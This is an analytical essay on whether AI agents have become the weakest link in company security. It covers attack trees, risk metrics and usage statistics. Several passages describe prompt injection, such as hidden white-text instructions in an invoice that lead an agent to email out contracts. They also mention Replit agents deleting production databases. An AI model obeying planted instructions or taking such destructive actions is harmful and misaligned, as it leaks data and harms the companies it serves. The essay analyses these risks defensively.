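# Is AI the Weakest Link in Company Security? How the Claim Is Measured and Judged

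## What the claim says and what a company has to protect

Since the middle of 2025, security firms, investors and trade journalists have argued that AI tools have replaced employees as the weakest link in company security. The weakest link is the part of a defence that limits how secure the whole can be. For about twenty-five years, the industry usually gave that label to people, such as the clerk who clicks on a malicious link or the manager who reuses a password. The newer claim is mostly about AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools and take actions, such as reading mail, running commands or changing records.

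An early version of the claim appeared in July 2025, when IT Brew, a news site for people who run company computer systems, wrote "You are the weakest link, AI." IT Brew drew on research by two vendors. One of them, SquareX, had studied agents that use a web browser on an employee's behalf. Audrey Adeline of SquareX told IT Brew that employees at least get some security training, whereas an agent keeps going with its task and can reach every application and password that its user can. As a short-term remedy, Adeline recommended detection inside the browser, which SquareX sells, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires Browser Security Firm SquareX*. Zscaler (2026) announced the acquisition the following February.

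The other vendor was Netcraft, which finds and takes down phishing sites. Its researchers asked language models for the login pages of various brands and got the right site 66% of the time. About 29% of the answers were addresses that were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5% belonged to unrelated brands. IT Brew printed these figures but described all the wrong answers as fake or compromised sites. An attacker could register the unclaimed addresses and wait for visitors, but this hazard has little to do with agents holding an employee's permissions.

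Pivot Point Security (2026) went further in January, writing that agentic AI "has become the weakest cybersecurity element". It argues that companies rush agents into use without controls and give them too much access, and that agents are easier for attackers to manipulate than people are. The article contains no count of incidents and no named victim. Its main source is Jason Rebholz, chief executive of Evoke Security, which sells a security platform for AI agents. Pivot Point is a consultancy that the financial-services group CBIZ bought in June 2023 (CBIZ, 2023). The services it advertises in *AI Governance, Policy and Advisory Services* include threat modelling (working out in advance how an attack might go), which Rebholz complains that companies have skipped.

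*The New Weakest Link* (Yunger and Chen, 2026) states the claim most fully. Oren Yunger invests in security start-ups at the venture firm Notable Capital, and Dave Chen works at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. They write that the weak link is no longer the employee who clicks on a suspicious email but "the AI agent they created last Tuesday to automate their workflow." Staff can set up such an agent in minutes without asking anyone. It takes on its creator's permissions and often keeps them after the creator has left the company. Much of the essay is about the market, including $87 billion of security mergers and acquisitions in 2025 and the movement of venture money towards young companies. The essay uses asterisks to mark two of the firms it draws on, Anthropic and Token Security, as Notable holdings. Notable later published a list of thirty promising security start-ups, and nine were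 its own holdings, according to *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)*, published by Upstarts Media, Notable's media partner for the list.

The claim may still be true. People who sell protection for agents probably see more agents with weak protection than anyone else. But the claim is a comparison, and none of the three articles compares how often agents and employees let attackers in.

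IBM (2026) uses almost the same words to describe the weak point of an AI system rather than of a company's security. "AI's Weakest Link" is a heading in its July press release on the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a study conducted by the Ponemon Institute and sponsored by IBM, which sells both AI and security software. Under that heading, IBM reports that the most common causes of breaches aimed at AI models and applications lay in the systems around them, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, puts it more bluntly: "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." In SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of 'Connective Tissue' Risks*, the network-equipment maker Cisco also locates the problem in the "connective tissue" between models and company data.

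The security firm Sophos calls enterprise AI the fastest-growing source of new exposure for businesses, according to *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026). This is a claim about growth, so AI could still be a small part of a company's total exposure.

### The older saying about people

Mc Mahon (2020), in *In Defence of the Human Factor*, traces the saying that people are the weakest link to two books, Bruce Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* (2000) and Kevin Mitnick and William Simon's *The Art of Deception* (2002). Schneier, in his chapter *The Human Factor*, imagines a computer with flawless cryptography, software and networking, and points out that somebody still has to use it. Mitnick, a famous hacker, came to the same view as an attacker. Sasse and Flechais, in *Why Do We Need It?*, recount that he hardly ever cracked a password, because it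 was easier to trick people into revealing one.

People who call humans the weakest link now quote a 2025 report on data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, which found a human element in 60% of them. IT Brew's *Why some cybersecurity professionals are sick of hearing* (2025), which was published a month before the same site called AI the weakest link, cites the figure. It counts breaches in which a person played some part, but it doesn't show whether that part mattered more than whatever else went wrong in the same breach.

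Researchers objected to the saying almost as soon as it appeared. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and then held 30 long interviews there and at a construction firm. Half the respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left that question blank, so the true share may well be higher. When the researchers asked why, the reasons people gave had to do with the password rules. One employee had to change passwords every month and could remember them only by writing them down. Others under the same rule used name1, name2, name3. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced changes, though meant to improve security, lowered it overall, and that security departments then took the results as proof that users were careless and made the rules even stricter.

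These are users' own accounts of their conduct, and users have an obvious reason to blame the rules. But carelessness as a fixed trait doesn't explain why people at the construction firm, where computer security was poor and the threats were plain to see, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

Schneier later took the same side. In *Security Design* (2016), he wrote, "We must stop trying to fix the user to achieve security." By then, the industry had spent two decades teaching people that links are there for clicking. Mc Mahon adds that the saying refers to end users and exempts engineers, implying that the software is sound, yet Apple alone issued about 20 security updates for its phone system in 2019. Blaming an individual is also convenient, because a company can discipline a clerk far more easily than it can rebuild its network. The email-security vendor Abnormal AI also defends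 users in *What Is the Weakest Link in Cybersecurity?* (2026), which blames out-of-date training rather than staff and ends by offering a demonstration of the company's training product.

The objection applies to AI with little change. Adeline's main complaint was that an agent has "the same privilege level as a user", a level that someone at the company or at the agent's vendor decided to give it.

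### How an intrusion runs from entry point to loss

In an invented but ordinary case, a bookkeeper at a pump manufacturer gets an email that seems to come from a supplier, follows the link to a copy of the company's login page, and types in a password. The company asks for no second proof of identity, so the attacker uses the password to open the bookkeeper's mailbox. An old message there gives the address of a file server. The server's software has a known flaw, and nobody has installed the fix its maker released four months ago. The attacker uses the flaw to gain an administrator's rights and copies the customer records. The attacker then scrambles the company's files, which stops the factory for nine days, and demands money to restore them.

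The phishing email was the entry point, the way the attacker first got in. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as the flaw in the server's software or a login page that accepts a password alone. A control is any measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful, such as access limits, patching (installing fixes) or monitoring. The pump maker lacked at least two controls. Its attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send something into its systems or get something out, including every mailbox, the login page and any server that an outsider can reach.

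From here on, a breach means an incident in which investigators confirm that data reached someone not entitled to it. The pump maker had a breach because the attacker copied the customer records. If the attacker had only scrambled the files, the company would still have lost the nine days and borne most of the cost, but without a breach.

It is hard to say which link was weakest here. A more suspicious bookkeeper would have stopped this attack, and a second login step probably would have too. A patched server would have kept it much smaller. Mc Mahon prefers an analogy from the psychologist James Reason, who compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up.

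### Where AI sits in a company

The simplest case is a public chatbot, which an employee opens in a browser. Whatever the employee types or pastes into it leaves the company. An assistant built into office software can typically search its user's mail, documents and calendar. A customer-facing application, such as a support bot on the company's website, accepts text from anyone on the internet. Coding tools read and write the company's own software, and many can run commands on a programmer's machine.

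Agents can do several of these things at once. RK writes that much security thinking still assumes that a user types, a model answers and a human reads the answer, while systems now in use write to databases and set off further automated steps, sometimes with no human involved. Some agents run inside software that the company already had. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agents staff build in customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's own credentials and go undetected by the controls that monitor devices and logins. In a Notable Capital and Morgan Stanley survey of security chiefs at just over 100 large companies, 71% said they already had agents in production, according to Upstarts Media.

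Prompt injection is the attack most particular to these systems. An attacker plants text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Suppose the pump maker has an agent that sorts incoming invoices. An outsider sends an invoice with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward last year's supplier contracts to an outside address. The bookkeeper wouldn't see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions. The model has no dependable way to tell the two apart, which is also why the problem is hard to fix. If it has permission to send email, it may send the contracts without anyone having stolen a password. Yunger and Chen give a case from ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle internal requests. Its assistant could pick up malicious instructions from help articles while answering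 an innocent question. The researchers who discovered this called it expected behaviour under certain default settings rather than a bug. In the Pivot Point Security article, Rebholz likens prompt injection to social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker, and says agents are more easily tricked than humans. That may be right, but Rebholz offers no test comparing the two.

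Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use for work without the company's approval, from chatbots on private accounts to home-made agents the security team doesn't know about. Yunger and Chen describe Moltbot, a free assistant that spread by word of mouth and needs wide access to its user's messages, files and calendar. Within a week of looking, Token Security found employees actively using it at 22% of its customers. That figure is a share of companies, so one user may be enough for a company to count, and it covers only companies that had already hired a security firm. Shadow AI can be classed as a risk from employees or a risk from AI. *Why employees, not threat actors, are 2026’s biggest risk*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar in August 2026, treats it as a reason to keep worrying about staff, while Yunger and Chen count much the same behaviour against AI.

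### Four roles that the claim runs together

"AI is the weakest link" can refer to any of four situations, and a company would defend against each of them differently.

| Role of AI | What goes wrong | Example in the three articles |
|---|---|---|
| The thing attacked | An outsider gets the company's own AI system to leak data or take a harmful action | ServiceNow's assistant, in Yunger and Chen |
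| A channel for leaks | Staff put confidential material into an AI tool; no attacker is necessary | The danger of data leakage through Moltbot, in Yunger and Chen |
| The author of flawed code | A coding tool writes a vulnerability and the company puts it into use | None |
| The attacker's tool | An attacker uses AI to write lures, find flaws or run an intrusion | An espionage campaign, in Yunger and Chen |

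The espionage campaign is the most dramatic example in Yunger and Chen's essay. Anthropic, which disrupted it in the autumn of 2025, believes it was the first carried out largely by AI on its own, with an agent doing 80–90% of the operational work. The campaign is good evidence about attackers but almost no evidence about the agents that employees create, because an attacker with such a tool can use it against a company that uses no AI at all. Two more of their examples fit none of the four roles. Agents at the software company Replit deleted production databases with no attacker present, and the worst flaw in n8n, a platform for automating work with AI, was a traditional vulnerability that let outsiders take control without a password. The ServiceNow case supports the claim most directly, but the researchers showed what an attacker could do, not that anyone had done it.

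Other publications keep the roles apart. *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026), published by a security vendor, has separate chapters on attacks that use AI, attacks against AI, and data leakage. Security staff seem to separate them too. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI-written phishing and other attacks. The World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook for 2026 describes attention shifting from attackers' use of AI towards data that companies expose through their own systems. Both findings are about what people fear, which can change even if the incidents they experience do not.

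AI can also play two roles in one incident. If an attacker uses a model to write the false supplier's email, and the pump maker's invoice agent, rather than its bookkeeper, acts on it, then AI is both the tool and the target. Recording this only as an "AI incident" puts it in the same category as the salesperson pasting a price list into a chatbot, even though AI's role there was different.

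## Turning "weakest link" into something that can be checked

"Weakest link" has at least four meanings that a company could measure. The most literal is the step with the highest success rate when attackers try it, calculated as successful attempts divided by all attempts. A company rarely knows how many attacks on it failed, so success rates mostly come from phishing drills and penetration tests (authorised attacks to find a system's flaws).

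The weakest link could also mean the most common entry point, which is where the largest share of incidents began, counting only incidents whose entry point investigators could establish. Measuring this requires records of real incidents, which are only as reliable as the investigations behind them.

A finance director would probably care more about expected yearly loss, which is the number of incidents expected in a year multiplied by the average cost of each. Estimating it requires records of incidents and their costs across many years or many companies, because one rare disaster can cost more than all the other incidents combined.

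Finally, the weakest link could be the point where the next dollar of protection prevents the most loss. This is measured as the reduction in the company's total expected yearly loss from adding a control, divided by the control's yearly cost. This figure matters more to a security budget than any other, but it is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe the same company in the same year with and without the control.

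The answers can differ widely, as the example of the pump manufacturer shows. Suppose an attacker has four separate ways into the company: its invoice agent, its staff logins, a file server that outsiders can reach directly, and an old remote-access account that a machine supplier once used for maintenance. All the figures are invented.

| Way in | Attempts a year | Success rate | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss | Loss removed per dollar spent |
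|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 4 | 50% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $3.20 |
| Staff logins | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $2.40 |
| File server | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $1.80 |
| Old supplier account | 10 | 3% | 0.3 | $300,000 | $90,000 | $81.00 |

The last column depends on what a fix costs. Replacing the file server and the factory software on it would cost $100,000 a year and remove $180,000 of loss. Closing the supplier's forgotten account and checking for others like it would cost $1,000 and remove $81,000. So the weakest link is the agent by success rate, staff logins by frequency, the server by expected loss, and the supplier's account by return on spending.

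The agent would account for only about 5% of this company's expected loss, even though a vendor could truthfully say that attacks on it succeed 250 times as often as phishing emails. But that share could grow quickly. If attackers sent 40 malicious invoices a year instead of four, the agent would become the most common entry point and would cost the company as much as the server. A high success rate is therefore worth knowing about even where few attackers have exploited it yet.

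### Easiest routes and hardest steps

Those figures are calculated as if each way in were separate. The intrusion described earlier used two of them, first the bookkeeper's login and then the server. If a second login step and a patch are each credited with preventing the whole nine-day stoppage, the same nine days are counted twice.

An attack tree is a diagram that shows such combinations. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top. Below it are four methods, any one of which is enough: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for a faulty installation. Other branches need several steps together. For example, to get the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud.

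If an attacker can choose among several routes, a sensible one takes the cheapest, so that route's cost is the cost of reaching the goal. If the attacker has to complete every step, the cost is the sum of the steps. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk) gives the matching rules for other quantities. For skill, an attacker who has to complete every step needs enough for the hardest one. Someone who writes convincing emails but can't exploit a server flaw will get into the pump maker's mailbox and no further.

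A company is only as secure as the least secure route into it, so the saying about the weakest link holds when comparing routes. It doesn't hold for the controls along a single route. An attacker has to get past all of them, so the route is at least as secure as its best control.

Attack trees also show why a fix can achieve less than its buyer expects. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. The owner could pay this person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead.

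Schneier also found that the places people worry about usually aren't the vulnerable ones. Users of the email-encryption program PGP debated which of two key lengths to use, although recording a victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking a key of either length. For the same reason, surveys of what security staff fear are weak evidence of where a company is vulnerable.

Attackers can change course, which makes it harder to estimate what the next dollar of security spending will achieve. The Gordon-Loeb model, a standard way to calculate how much to spend on protecting information, leaves out the attacker's decisions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes them, and the defender's best level of spending is then generally substantially higher. That level can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so two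 companies that are almost equally vulnerable may have good reason to spend very different amounts.

Attacks that share a step cause another problem. In an example from Mauw and Oostdijk, an intruder can steal a building's key, force the lock or pick it, but must then open the door. Suppose that defences against the three methods cost $4 each, while an alarm on the door costs $5. An analyst who buys the cheapest defence against each attack in turn will spend $12, although the alarm alone would stop all three. Mauw and Oostdijk show that the cost of defence, unlike the cost of attack, doesn't satisfy the rule that lets an analyst calculate the answer branch by branch. A company therefore can't find its best purchase by scoring its weak points separately and ranking them.

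The economist Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compared weakest-link defence with two other kinds. If a city's safety depends on the lowest point of its wall, the least diligent builder decides the outcome, so security depends on the minimum effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, security depends on the maximum effort, which Varian calls "best shot". If the strength of one wall depends on everyone's combined labour, the efforts add up. Many real systems are mixtures. In an attack tree, the weakest defence matters most when the attacker can choose between routes, and the strongest matters most, roughly, when the attacker must complete several steps in succession.

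Varian asked how much effort people would make if each weighed their own benefit from a working system against their own costs. In a weakest-link system, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by exceeding it. Where efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free ride. As more people join, a system of combined effort becomes more reliable, but a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio.

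Employees who create their own AI agents may push a company towards the weakest-link case. If each agent a salesperson creates opens another route to the customer records, the safety of those records depends on the salesperson with the least reason to protect them. A filter on everything that leaves the company would weaken this effect because it would cover every route.

However, attackers don't always look for the weakest point. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if a single weakness is enough to cause harm. The paper argues that someone who attacks millions of people needs the whole campaign to be profitable. A dog's name may occasionally give access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.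 This explains how a weakness can have a high success rate in tests and hardly appear in incident records. The argument applies only to mass attacks, since a gang targeting one pump manufacturer can afford to look up such details.

### A worked example with an AI agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to assess an AI agent. Its example is a developer who runs an online booking business alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to help with customer email. The assistant can run commands, send messages and query the live customer database.

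In the most fully worked example, a malicious customer wants other customers' records. The attacker has two objectives, to mislead the assistant into following instructions hidden in a message and to have it send the records somewhere the attacker can get them. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each route to either objective as low, moderate or high, based on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and how well existing controls block the route. They take the rating of the likeliest route to each objective. Because the attack needs both, they use the lower of the two ratings for the attack as a whole.

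Risk is likelihood times harm, each scored 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high. The harm here is high because the law treats the exposure of customer data severely.

| Setup | Misleading the assistant | Getting the records out | Likelihood of the whole attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| With a sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| With a sandbox and restricted outgoing channels | High | Low | Low | 3 |

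The sandbox is a sealed environment where the assistant's commands can't reach the network. Data can still leave through the assistant's messaging functions, which run outside the sandbox, so the risk stays at 9. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer limits whom the assistant can email and removes anything from its messages that could carry data out.

The assistant is equally easy to mislead in all three setups. Its job is to read customer email, so the developer can't simply block that email. A test of only whether the assistant obeys hidden instructions would therefore give the same success rate for the setup with a risk of 9 and the one with a risk of 3. Van hamme and colleagues call the lower of the two likelihoods the weakest link, but this is the attacker's weakest link, meaning the step where the business is best defended.

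Another of their scenarios involves no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the assistant leaves out the condition about payment and cancels paid bookings too. The risk is 6 by default and 3 if the assistant can only read the database, though read-only access also prevents it from cancelling any bookings. The sandbox doesn't help here either, because the assistant has to reach the database to do its job. Van hamme and colleagues don't account for lost usefulness or the cost of the controls, so their scores can't show which control a company should spend money on next.

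Experts assign the ratings by judgement, on deliberately coarse scales, rather than by attacking a running system. A fall from 9 to 3 means that likelihood dropped from the top category to the bottom one, not that two-thirds of the risk has gone. An analyst can also miss a route. The method considers only the most likely route to each objective, so it may understate the risk when several routes are moderately likely to work. If an attacker had five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 83%, but the method would still count it as 30%. For this reason, Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at the whole attack surface as well as the easiest path.

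### Measuring the attack surface

*An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), by Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, proposed a way to do that for software. An outsider can use only what a program exposes: functions that receive or send data, channels such as network connections, and stored items such as files. For each of these, their metric divides the harm it allows by the effort an attacker needs to use it.

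Harm and effort are hard to observe, so the analyst uses substitutes. For a function, the privilege level it runs with stands in for harm, and the access an attacker must already have to use it stands in for effort. The analyst turns these levels into numbers, divides harm by effort, and adds up the ratios separately for functions, channels and stored items. These three totals make up the program's attack surface.

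Suppose the pump maker's invoice agent has fairly broad privileges, which score 4, and anyone can send it an invoice, so the effort of reaching it scores 1. Its ratio of privileges to effort is 4. A control panel has full privileges, which score 5, but only administrators can open it, so the effort also scores 5 and the ratio is 1. The agent's inbox therefore contributes four times as much to the attack surface as the control panel, although an attacker could do more damage through the control panel.

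Attack surface measures opportunity. Risk also depends on whether the software has flaws, whether anyone attacks it and what the company would lose. Manadhata and Wing warn that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. Two manufacturers with identical software have identical attack surfaces, even if a criminal gang is targeting only one of them. The Sophos claim about exposure is also about opportunity, so it could be true even if AI causes few incidents and little loss. The metric also can't rank an AI agent against a bookkeeper, because it covers only software.

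### The model together with its permissions

Comparing AI with employees requires a definition of what counts as the AI. The booking assistant used the same model in every setup, and its risk depended on what the model could access. It therefore makes sense to assess the model together with its data, tools and permissions.

Several papers from 2026 draw the boundary in roughly this place. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a large language model system as the whole deployment, including the model and its instructions, the documents and memory it draws on, its tools, the monitoring around it and the people who operate it. They observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

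*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) treats the model as one component of a healthcare assistant that also includes a web application, patient records and outside services. In a simple version of its attack tree, an attacker who wants patient records has to control what reaches the model before using prompt injection, either by posing as an ordinary user or by intercepting someone else's messages. Across the full analysis, ordinary intrusions, attacks on the model's workings and manipulative prompts often converged on a few main paths with shared choke points. A study of the model alone would have missed the conventional steps in those paths, including some of the best places to put a control.

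Nagaraja and Bahsi also ask which combination of controls makes the attack paths hardest to exploit for each unit of cost. This comes close to the return on the next dollar, but it measures ease of exploitation rather than money lost. They adapt the industry's standard severity scores for software flaws. For attacks specific to language models, they had to rely on stated assumptions because no catalogued flaw existed.

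An attacker may also plant something in an agent's memory that affects an unrelated task weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested attacks that build up across sessions. A low attack success rate in a single-conversation test is therefore weak evidence that an agent with memory is secure. Chu classified the papers without a second person checking, but this is more likely to have affected the exact counts than the finding that a whole type of test is missing.

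Chu also argues that a control in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Controls in other layers can still help. The restrictions on the booking assistant's outgoing channels detected no deception, but they cut the risk by limiting what a deceived assistant could do.

If the wide boundary assigns everything that an agent touches to "the AI", almost any failure in a modern company could count as an AI failure, and the weakest-link claim would become true by definition. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang set a reasonable limit by including an ordinary security flaw only when the language model changes how an attack proceeds or what it does. Their test excludes a database flaw that anyone could exploit through a web form, but includes it when a model writes the database commands from a user's plain-English request.

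The same boundary should apply to people. A fair comparison tests the invoice agent and the bookkeeper, each with their usual permissions, against attackers who want the same thing. If the company gave the agent more access than the bookkeeper has, a worse result for the agent may be due as much to that access as to any greater readiness to follow bad instructions.

### What would prove the claim wrong

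Even with a clear boundary, a claim can be so loose that no evidence could count against it. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no period without one shows it is secure. Anyone who predicts a failure without giving a date can therefore never be proved wrong. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the prediction that somebody will guess it.

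Replacing "will" with "can" makes the claim even harder to check, since it then means only that the failure is possible. Adding a condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't help either. Whenever no failure occurs, a supporter of the claim can reply that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

Herley was mainly concerned with how people justify security measures. They can always cite a new attack as a reason to add a control, but if no observation could refute the justification for a control, no observation can give them a reason to remove it. A company that buys protection for its agents on such grounds will never find out whether the protection was necessary.

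Comparing companies that have a control with companies that lack it is better, but finding no difference between them may still prove little. Herley gives three reasons. A control may make no difference until an emergency, just as lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring a weakness only because they have an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting any effect would probably take millions of users and several years. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which finding no difference would refute the claim.

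"AI is the weakest link" is easier to test than most of Herley's examples because it is a comparison. Before looking at the results, whoever tests it has to decide which companies and what period it covers, which other weak points to compare AI with, and what counts as part of the AI system. Each meaning of the phrase can then be refuted in its own way.

If the weakest link is the step where an attacker is most likely to succeed, the claim fails when testers with equal skill, time and aims succeed more often by another route than through the AI systems. The testers have to aim for a harmful result, such as customer records leaving the company. Otherwise, the restricted booking assistant would score as badly as the unrestricted one.

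If "weakest link" means the most common entry point, the claim that AI is the weakest link is false when another entry point accounts for more of the period's incidents. Investigators may be unable to tell if too many incidents are unexplained. Suppose 30 incidents began with stolen passwords, 10 began with AI systems, and 40 have an unknown entry point. Passwords lead among the explained incidents, but AI systems could still be the more common entry point if enough of the unexplained incidents began with them.

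If "the weakest link" means the weak point with the largest expected yearly loss, the claim about AI fails when another weak point costs more per year and the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the two estimates. The records have to cover enough years or companies to include several of the rare, very expensive incidents.

If "weakest link" means the best place to spend the next dollar, the claim is false when that dollar would prevent more loss elsewhere. Loss should be measured across the whole company, after attackers have had time to change their methods. If a company halves the successful attacks on its AI agents but then loses the amount it saved to attacks through staff logins, the spending hasn't reduced its total loss.

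## Measuring whether AI use grows faster than the controls on it

A small source of loss can become a large one if it grows quickly, and security firms often argue that companies adopt AI faster than they can secure it. *AI Resilience*, from BDO, an accounting and consulting firm with a cybersecurity practice, makes this argument about most organisations. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* describes AI adoption as "outpacing oversight". *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning that non-human identities, the accounts that programs and AI agents use, are growing beyond what existing systems can track.

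Testing this claim takes at least four figures, because AI use and the controls on it must each be measured at the same two dates. Supporters rarely give all four. Zscaler (2026), which sells security for internet traffic and AI tools, announced in January that adoption was accelerating faster than oversight. It gave precise growth rates for use, but reported only one fact about oversight, that many organisations lack a basic inventory of their AI models. That gap may be serious, but a single observation can't show that it has widened.

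AI use and the controls on it also need to be measured in the same unit. If the amount of data employees send to AI tools doubles and the number of companies with an AI policy falls, the two changes can't be compared directly.

| Unit | Measure of use | Matching measure of control |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Employees who regularly use AI | Employees who do so through accounts the company manages |
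| Applications | AI tools in use | Tools that the company has listed and approved |
| Agents | Agents running | Agents with a known owner and a date for review or removal |
| Data | Amount sent to AI tools | Amount that passes through a filter the company runs |
| Permissions | Records and systems that AI tools can reach | Access that an audit has confirmed the tools need |

Even with all four numbers in the same unit, "faster" could mean either that the share of AI use under control is falling or that the amount outside control is rising. When use grows quickly, the amount outside control can rise even while the share under control increases. If use triples, the uncontrolled share has to fall by two-thirds to keep the uncontrolled amount the same.

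### Traffic, data and applications

Zscaler's service sits between its customers' staff and the internet, so it can count their transactions with AI tools. In 2025 it recorded 989.3 billion transactions with AI and machine-learning applications from about 9,000 organisations, 83% more than in 2024. Zscaler first announced an increase of 91% and corrected it in February 2026, so both figures are in circulation. Customers sent 18,033 terabytes of data to these applications, up 93%, and the number of applications quadrupled to more than 3,400.

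The growth in data mostly reflects the growth in transactions. If transactions rose by 83% and data by 93%, the average transaction carried only about 5% more data than the year before. Zscaler's announcement gives no customer count for 2024, so some of the growth could also come from new customers. Zscaler says its data covers how companies restrict AI as well as how they use it, so blocked requests may count as AI activity.

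Volume is also a poor guide to risk. Grammarly, a writing assistant, received 3,615 terabytes, a fifth of the total and nearly twice as much as ChatGPT. A tool that checks everything its user writes will receive a lot of text, most of it routine. The pump manufacturer's entire customer list is sensitive, but it would fit in a file smaller than a photograph.

One of Zscaler's measures comes closer to risk. Its software for preventing data loss, which checks outgoing material against a company's rules, recorded 410 million violations involving ChatGPT, including attempts to share medical records and source code. That is about one violation for every 280 ChatGPT transactions. Each recorded violation is also evidence that the software worked at least well enough to detect it, and a company without such software would have recorded none.

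The number of applications is also misleading, because use is concentrated in a few of them. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security firm that Akamai has bought. On average, the four most popular AI applications in an organisation each reach more than 20% of its staff. Beyond the tenth application the figure is below 5%, and by the thirtieth it is almost zero. So when the number of applications quadruples, most of the new ones probably have very few users. They still make an inventory harder to keep, and one salesperson using an obscure tool to summarise contracts can cause a leak.

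Use is concentrated among people as well as among applications. In the LayerX data, the average user had 36 AI conversations, while each of the heaviest 5% of users had at least 144. These heavy users account for at least a fifth of all conversations (5% of 144, divided by 36). Akamai said in its press release that they write most prompts. That could be true, because 144 is the minimum for this group and a conversation can contain many prompts, but these figures don't establish it.

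Akamai's report also finds that a small share of conversations is much longer than the rest, and treats this as further evidence that a few heavy users drive the risk. But this doesn't show that the people who have the longest conversations are also the ones who ask the most questions. Someone who asks 150 short questions about spreadsheet formulas is a heavy user by number of questions but not by conversation length.

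This concentration matters for control because a count of users gives everyone equal weight. If a company moved only its heaviest 5% of users to managed accounts, the share of users under control would hardly change, but at least a fifth of conversations would come under control. Counting users or conversations doesn't show whether that fifth includes the most sensitive material.

### What Verizon's 45% measures

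The most widely repeated figure on the growth of workplace AI comes from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) by Verizon, which sells security services. The report combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 45% of employees now regularly use AI "(authorized or not)" on their company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The 45% includes employees who use an assistant that their company bought and told everyone to use. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in the opening summary of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that "employee use of unapproved 'shadow AI' tripled to 45%".

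The mistake is easy to make because the figure appears under a heading about shadow AI, directly after a sentence about unauthorised services. Further down, the press release more accurately describes an increase in frequent use of AI tools. The business publication Verdict made the mistake when it reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had risen from 15% to 45%, as did LayerX, which sells software to detect shadow AI. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) correctly quoted the words "authorized or not" but still took the report as evidence of exponential growth in unauthorised use.

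Verizon does have some evidence about tools companies haven't approved. Security Point Break (2026) reports that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. An extension is a small program added to a browser, and some can read every page the user opens. Akamai found that nearly 75% of AI extensions ask for high or critical permissions. These figures cover only one kind of unapproved tool, so total unapproved use may well be higher than 15%. They also cover a single year, so they can't show growth.

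Shadow AI also became the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in Verizon's data-loss records, with a share four times as large as the year before. This is evidence that unauthorised AI use grew. However, data-loss software reports only what its owner has set it to detect. If many companies added rules about AI sites in 2025, alerts would have risen even if employees had not changed their behaviour. The fourfold rise probably reflects both employees' behaviour and new rules, and the share of alerts doesn't separate the two.

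### Managed accounts can grow faster than AI use and still fall behind

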